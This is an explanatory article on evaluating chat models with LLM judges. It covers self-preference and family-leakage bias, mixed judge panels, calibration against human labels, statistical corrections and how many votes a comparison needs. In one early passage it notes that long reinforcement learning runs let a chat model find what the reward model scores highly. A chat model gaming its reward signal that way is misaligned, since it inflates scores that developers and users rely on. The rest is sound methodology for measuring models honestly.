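Suppose a developer fine-tunes its chat model on answers from one outside model, trains the reward model on preference labels from that outside model, and builds the judge from it too. Fine-tuning teaches the chat model the outside model's style, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the traits favoured by the outside model's labels. The judge gives the chat model higher scores after each stage, whether or not people like the result.

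The low score for DPO suggests that the copied answers would cause most of the leakage. But Li, Sun and colleagues did not test a long reinforcement learning run, which gives a chat model many more chances to find what the reward model scores highly. Leakage rose steadily with the share of related answers, and the researchers found no safe threshold, so mixing in other data helps only in proportion to how much is added.

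A 2024 Microsoft project shows how hard it can be to tell which score to distrust. *Arena Learning*, by Luo, Sun and colleagues, describes training a chat model, WizardLM-β, with Llama-3-70B as the only judge. The model and several rivals answered the same prompts, and the judge scored the answers. Where WizardLM-β lost, the winning answer became an example for fine-tuning. Later stages used winning and losing answers as preference pairs, first for DPO and then to train a reward model. After three rounds, the same judge rated the trained model on WizardArena, a set of 2,000 test prompts.

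The smaller WizardLM-β rose from 871 to 1,274 Elo points. Luo and colleagues report that WizardArena's rankings agreed 98.79% with Chatbot Arena's human rankings, averaged over three measures. But that figure comes from models that people had already rated, and WizardLM-β had no human rating, so it can't show whether the judge favoured a model it had helped to train.

Other tests confirm that the model improved. Its average on four multiple-choice benchmarks, which need no judge, rose from 57.8 to 68.1, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 5.2 to 31.5. The in-house judge did not clearly favour the model, which scored level with Starling-LM-7B-Beta on WizardArena but 8.5 points higher on Arena-Hard. The model was trained against Command R+, Qwen1.5 and OpenChat, so it had not copied the judge's own answers.

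The results for the larger WizardLM-β are harder to interpret. WizardArena rated it slightly below Llama-3-70B (1,349 to 1,357), but it scored well above Llama-3-70B on Arena-Hard (64.3 to 41.1). Llama-3-70B judged its own answers in WizardArena, which may have raised its rating. But Arena-Hard may not be an independent check either, because WizardLM-β was trained on winning answers from rivals that included GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard's usual judge. This may have raised WizardLM-β's score.

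The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a similar problem in search and retrieval. Human assessors do rate systems as better when they are built with a model judge, but a leaderboard graded by the same judge no longer measures what its organisers intended.

### Hiding names and changing the instructions

An obvious precaution is to hide which model wrote each answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing the models' names. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

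| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put them near the top, so it had little room to show a larger bias. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers in the bottom half, but still higher than the other judges did. The average ranks are derived from the study's win rates and differences.

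Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, it was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Experiments by Li, Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a judge can respond to a familiar style without identifying its source. Their judges did about as well as random guessing at identifying answers from models they had taught, but still favoured those answers.

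The judges in the medical study normally scored accuracy, clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness before ranking the answers. Removing these criteria did no better, leaving a bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. This rules out the rubric as the main cause, but a more specific rubric might still reduce the bias. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so some of the judges' preferences for their own work may turn out to be correct.

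Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict has produced mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning substantially reduced harmful self-preference, especially in models trained for long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found no consistent benefit, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

Li, Sun and colleagues tried several remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model that had learnt from GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly picked the related answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points at first, 15.6 with reasoning and 18.3 with an altered prompt. Only a correction estimated from separate examples reduced it substantially, to 7.3.

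### Mixed panels and consensus

A panel of judges from several model families dilutes each judge's bias. If one judge in four favours a candidate by 8 points and the others are neutral, the average is off by 2. If both candidates have a related judge on the panel, the two biases partly cancel, but not completely, because some families favour their own models more than others do.

The choice of panel can change many individual results. In *Who Judges Matters*, a panel where one judge shared a family with one candidate disagreed with a balanced four-family panel on 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed the results of between 2.2% and 13.4% of comparisons. Not all of these changes come from family preference, since judges also disagree for other reasons. For example, a panel with only the Gemma judge differed from the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons,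 mainly because that judge often picked whichever answer came first.

For an in-house chat model, excluding judges related to either candidate is safer than trying to balance them. Related judges include relatives of the chat model's own base and of the models that supplied its training answers or preference labels.

Another approach keeps every judge but adjusts its ratings towards the panel's consensus. UDA does this with Elo ratings. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The judges' correlation with human preferences also rose by 24.7% on new subjects and judges. This result is more useful than the narrower range, because adjusting ratings towards a consensus naturally makes judges agree more.

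Consensus adjustment works only if most of the panel is right. It can make an unusually accurate judge slightly worse, and it leaves shared biases in place, as a majority vote does. If three of four judges descend from the model that generated the training data, the adjustment will move the independent judge's verdicts towards theirs.

### Regrading with several judge families

A developer can also have judges from different families grade the same answers and report each judge's results separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, did this to compare two generative reward models. They trained one only on whether its verdicts were correct, and the other also on how closely its reasons matched those of human annotators. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same chat model, and had four judges compare the resulting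 models on Arena-Hard v2.0.

| Judge | New method wins | Verdict-only method wins | Ties | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% | 17.3 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% | 5.5 points |

All four judges preferred the new method, which is much better evidence than one judge's verdict. Their margins averaged 12.9 points, but the largest was over four times the smallest. With 750 prompts, chance alone would typically move a margin by about 3.5 points, so neither of the two smaller margins would be convincing on its own.

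Family preference is unlikely to explain the spread, because both chat models started from the same Qwen-based model, so any favour towards that family should largely cancel. GPT-5.1 did have a link to the new method, since the smaller GPT-5 mini had helped to score the new reward model's reasons during training. But Gemini 3 Pro gave the new method an even larger margin. The judges may use different criteria, and we can't tell from their verdicts alone which margin is closest to what people would report.

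## Calibrating an in-house judge and reporting its results

When judges give different margins, a developer can tell which judge is closest to people's preferences only by comparing them with human labels. Calibrating a judge means adjusting it against these labels and then measuring the errors that remain. The developer can use those errors to correct the judge's win rates, unless the judge is too weak for a correction to help.

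### The calibration procedure

The order of the steps matters, because labels that helped to choose a judge can no longer test it fairly.

1. Collect human labels on answers from the newest version of the chat model and from the rivals it will face. Have several people label each pair, and keep every individual label.
2. Split the labels into a tuning set and a test set, with no prompt in both.
3. Measure how often people agree with one another.
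4. Try different judge models and instructions on the tuning set, and keep the combination that agrees with people most often.
5. Run that judge on the test set once, and report this result instead of the tuning score.
6. Repeat with fresh labels as the chat model changes.

A judge can look better than it is when developers treat agreement between people as a ceiling, as they often do. Suppose each annotator picks the answer that most people would prefer 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs. A majority vote of five annotators picks the preferred answer 94.2% of the time, so a judge as good as one annotator agrees with the majority on 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058, or about 77%, of pairs. The judge seems to beat the 68% ceiling only because a majority vote is less noisy than one person. A fairer test leaves one annotator out,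 then compares both that person and the judge with the combined label of the others.

Trying many sets of instructions also inflates the tuning score. With 250 labelled pairs and a true agreement of 70%, chance typically moves the measured agreement by about three points. The best of 40 equally good sets of instructions could therefore look six points better than it is. The inflation is usually smaller, because similar instructions produce many of the same verdicts. The test set shows how much of the gain was luck, unless the developer goes back to tuning after seeing the result.

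### Beam's in-house arena

Reflection followed much of this procedure for Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran an automated search over versions of the judge's instructions and kept the one that agreed best with people on a subset of the labels. The chosen instructions covered the same nine attributes that annotators rated. Reflection periodically recalibrated the judge with labels from its fortnightly rounds to keep it from drifting away from people's preferences as Beam changed.

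Reflection reports that the judge exceeded the ceiling set by agreement between annotators, but gives no figures and doesn't say whether this was measured on labels left out of the search. Each label was the average of the three most similar of five annotations, so a judge no better than a single annotator might also have exceeded the ceiling.

In the arena, the judge compares each candidate with six anchor models, ranging from weak to strong, on 455 open-ended prompts. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, with GLM-5.2 fixed at 1,000. Reflection ran the other candidates at the reasoning setting that ranked highest for chat on a public leaderboard, so that a poor choice of setting would not put them at a disadvantage.

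The range of anchors matters because a lopsided contest does little to separate two candidates. Candidates rated 1,000 and 1,044 would win 94.7% and 95.8% of comparisons against an anchor rated 500, a difference of about five prompts out of 455. Against an anchor rated 1,000, they would win 50% and 56.3%, a difference of about 29 prompts.

The arena predicted a 56.5% win rate for Beam against GLM-5.2, and the human raters' figure was 56.3%. This close match makes a large error by the judge unlikely for this pair of models, but it is only weak evidence against a small one. Reflection does not report how many human votes it collected. If it collected 500, the two figures would typically differ by about three points by chance, even with a perfect judge. A perfect judge would land within 0.2 points of the human figure about 5% of the time, a judge that overrated Beam by three points would do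 so about 3% of the time, and one that overrated it by ten points would almost never do so.

A matching total can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if the judge overrates Beam's advice and underrates its fiction. Several predictions would be much stronger evidence if they were recorded before the human vote and covered both close and lopsided pairs.

### Weak agreement and useful rankings

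Lushtaku and colleagues publish more detail about the judges in their JudgeArena software. The design comes from an earlier search over judge models, instructions, output formats, temperatures, written explanations and answer order, which aimed for both accuracy and low cost. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the software converts the two scores into a probability:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big)$$

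When B scores 10, it has a 57% chance of being the better answer if A scores 9, and a 94% chance if A scores 1.

The researchers compared several judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 100 English prompts for each of 20 frequently compared models. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking | Kappa with human votes | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
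|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | $0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) | 0.08 (0.05–0.11) | $0.74 |

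If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.17 means that the judge agrees with about 58.5% of votes. The researchers did only slightly better when they relabelled 200 French and English prompts by hand, with a kappa of 0.2. All the judges' kappas in the table are below this figure, although the paper describes the judges as outperforming it. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only judge here that its developer had trained specifically for judging, did worst.

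A judge that often disagrees with individual votes can still produce useful rankings, because a single vote is a poor guide to what most people prefer. Suppose voters split 60 to 40 on every prompt, and a judge always picks the majority's answer. It agrees with only 60% of votes, a kappa of about 0.2. If model A wrote the more popular answer on 65% of the prompts, the judge gives A a 65% win rate. The voters give it 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4, or 53%, so both rank A first.

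The judge in this example gets the order right but exaggerates the lead, turning about 21 Elo points into 108. Using probabilities instead of plain verdicts should reduce this problem, and it did lower the error when Lushtaku and colleagues estimated Elo ratings for the 20 models from 2,000 judged comparisons. The remaining error averaged 54 points per model, more than Beam's 44-point lead over GLM-5.2. A judge with errors of that size can separate strong models from weak ones but not close rivals. The wide intervals on the rank correlations also suggest this, since the test covered only 20 models and many were similar in strength.

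Agreement also varied between languages. For three languages it was not clearly better than chance, and JudgeArena excludes them by default. A developer whose users write in several languages therefore needs human labels in each.

### Correcting a win rate for judge error

Running a judge on more prompts narrows the interval around the win rate it reports but doesn't remove the judge's bias. Reflection's general method for comparing versions of a model resamples the test tasks 10,000 times to produce an interval. Reflection acknowledges that this interval doesn't cover systematic grading errors.

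A developer that has measured a judge's error rates can work backwards to the true win rate. Suppose the judge reports that a candidate wins 60% of its comparisons. On human-labelled pairs, the same judge called 85% of the true wins and 30% of the true losses "wins". If the true win rate is θ, then

$$0.60 = 0.85\,\theta + 0.30\,(1 - \theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.85 - 0.30} \approx 0.545$$

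The corrected win rate is 54.5%. In 1,000 comparisons, the judge would count 464 of the 545 true wins and 136 of the 455 losses as wins, for a total of 600 wins.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula, which statisticians Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

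Here *p̂* is the reported win rate, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of true wins that the judge labels as wins, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of true losses that it labels as losses (70% in the example). The correction can also raise a score. If the candidate's true win rate were 90%, the reported win rate with this judge would be only 79.5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general correction that doesn't require separate error rates. The judge evaluates every prompt, people label a random sample, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's overall average. Suppose the judge's verdicts give a 60% win rate on the main set. On the labelled sample, its verdicts give 61% and the human labels give 55%. The judge overestimates the win rate by six points on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 54%. The same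 calculation works for ratings, where the error is the judge's rating minus the human rating.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge contributes:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{people}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{main}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

The estimate adds λ times the difference between the judge's win rates on the two sets to the human win rate on the sample. This is the original method when λ is 1, and the judge's results have no effect when λ is 0. With λ at 0.4, the example gives 55 + 0.4 × (60 − 61), or 54.6%. The best λ is higher when the judge follows people's preferences more closely.

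*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty of each method. The table applies the paper's formulas to the judge from the earlier example, whose error-table entries are 85% and 30%. It assumes a true win rate of 54.5%, 500 prompts with only a judge's verdict, and another 200 with both a verdict and a human label.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
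|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw win rate | 60% | ±4.3 points, ignoring bias |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 54.5% | ±12.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 54.5% | ±7.7 points |
| PPI++, best λ | 54.5% | ±6.1 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 54.5% | ±6.9 points |

The judge's raw score has the narrowest margin of error but is centred on the wrong value. Using the human labels alone works better than two of the three corrections. PPI++ works slightly better than the human labels alone, with the judge adding as much information as 57 extra human labels. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from this judge would add only as much as about 90 labels.

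Tests on real votes support this modest view of what a judge adds. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, none would have produced a more precise win rate than the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was one judge accurate enough to do so. With this correction, a judge has to be right about 85% of the time to give a more precise win rate than human labels alone, assuming the two models are evenly matched and the judge recognises wins and losses equally well.

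Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using roughly 400 to 500 Chatbot Arena votes for each pair and treating a tenth of them as the labelled sample. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, almost useless for a quantity between 0% and 100%. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, but the 40 to 50 labelled votes alone would give an interval of about 25 points, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing.

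A judge is more useful when the version under test has no human labels, as with the many checkpoints a training run produces between labelling rounds. But the developer then has to use labels from an earlier version, and corrections based on those labels can fail badly.

### When the corrections fail

The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the developer measured them on an early checkpoint, and training then taught the chat model to write more confidently. The judge still labels 85% of true wins as wins, but it now also labels 45% of true losses as wins, up from 30%. If the true win rate is 54.5%, the judge's labels give a win rate of 66.8%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 66.9%, so the developer would publish a figure that is 12 points too high.

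Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, can go wrong when the labelled sample has a different true win rate from the main set, even if the judge's error rates haven't changed, as Lee and colleagues show. For example, if the labelled sample came from an early checkpoint with a true win rate of 40%, the original judge would report 52%, an error of 12 points. Subtracting those 12 points from the new checkpoint's 60% gives 48%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the true win rate of 54.5%.

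*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the errors can be on real answers. Fiedler had judges mark two chat models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction used the same error rates for both models, while PPI++ used separate labels for each.

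| Subject | True difference | Raw judge | Shared Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its value of *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this number, so a value near 0.1 magnifies any error in the reported score about tenfold. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

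In the mathematics test, the judge's error rates did not differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead when the models were practically tied. A shared correction can therefore mislead when two models are close, and Fiedler treats similar error rates as necessary but not sufficient for using one. These tests measured correctness, so the errors may be smaller or larger for judgments of preference.

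For a final comparison, it is safest to collect fresh labels on both models' answers to a random sample of the prompts under test. The developer should not reuse labels from tuning the judge, because the judge will seem more accurate on those than it is elsewhere. Neither correction can fix bias in the labels themselves, so if annotators favor flattery, the corrected win rate will still be too high for the model that flatters more.

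### How many human votes a comparison needs

Small differences take a surprising number of votes to confirm. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for a comparison between two models:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, and *n* is the number of votes that name a winner. With that many votes, the developer has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

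| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56.3% (Beam against GLM-5.2) | about 660 |
| 55% | about 1,050 |
| 52% | about 6,600 |
| 51% | about 26,300 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many votes. One of Reflection's fortnightly rounds, with one combined label for each of about 250 prompts, could reliably detect a 60% win rate but not a 55% one. Close contests are common enough for this to matter. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, six had win rates within ten points of an even split.

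These numbers are a best case. Ties don't count, so if a fifth of voters call a tie, confirming a 56% win rate takes about 910 votes instead of 730. Votes on the same prompt also tend to agree, which makes each extra one less informative. If those votes have a correlation of 0.2, five of them carry as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 2.8, independent votes. A developer with a fixed budget learns more about the win rate from new prompts than from extra votes on old ones, but still needs some repeated votes to measure agreement between people.

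Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the difference before planning the full study. A pilot can show that one model is far ahead, but it is unreliable for planning a close comparison. If a model wins 56% of 50 votes, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter to users, then collect enough votes to detect it. If the developer can't collect that many, it should report the comparison as inconclusive, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the models are equally good.

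### What to disclose

Fiedler's checklist asks for the error rates and the design behind any correction. JudgeArena saves the settings, software versions and a digital fingerprint of the judge's instructions with each run, so that others can detect changes. An outsider checking a claim about a chat model would need at least the following:

- The exact versions and settings of the models, the source of the prompts, and the answers themselves where licences and privacy allow.
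- The judge's version and full instructions, how it handled answer order and ties, and any family link to the chat models, reward model or training data.
- Who labelled the answers, which checkpoints wrote them, what instructions the annotators had, and how often they agreed before any filtering.
- How many judge set-ups the developer tried, and how well the chosen one agreed with people on labels not used for tuning.
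- The judge's error rates on true wins and true losses, separately for each model and with intervals.
- The raw and corrected win rates, the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover, including test–retest disagreement.
- Every comparison between the judge's predictions and human votes, including the misses, with the number of votes and ties in each.
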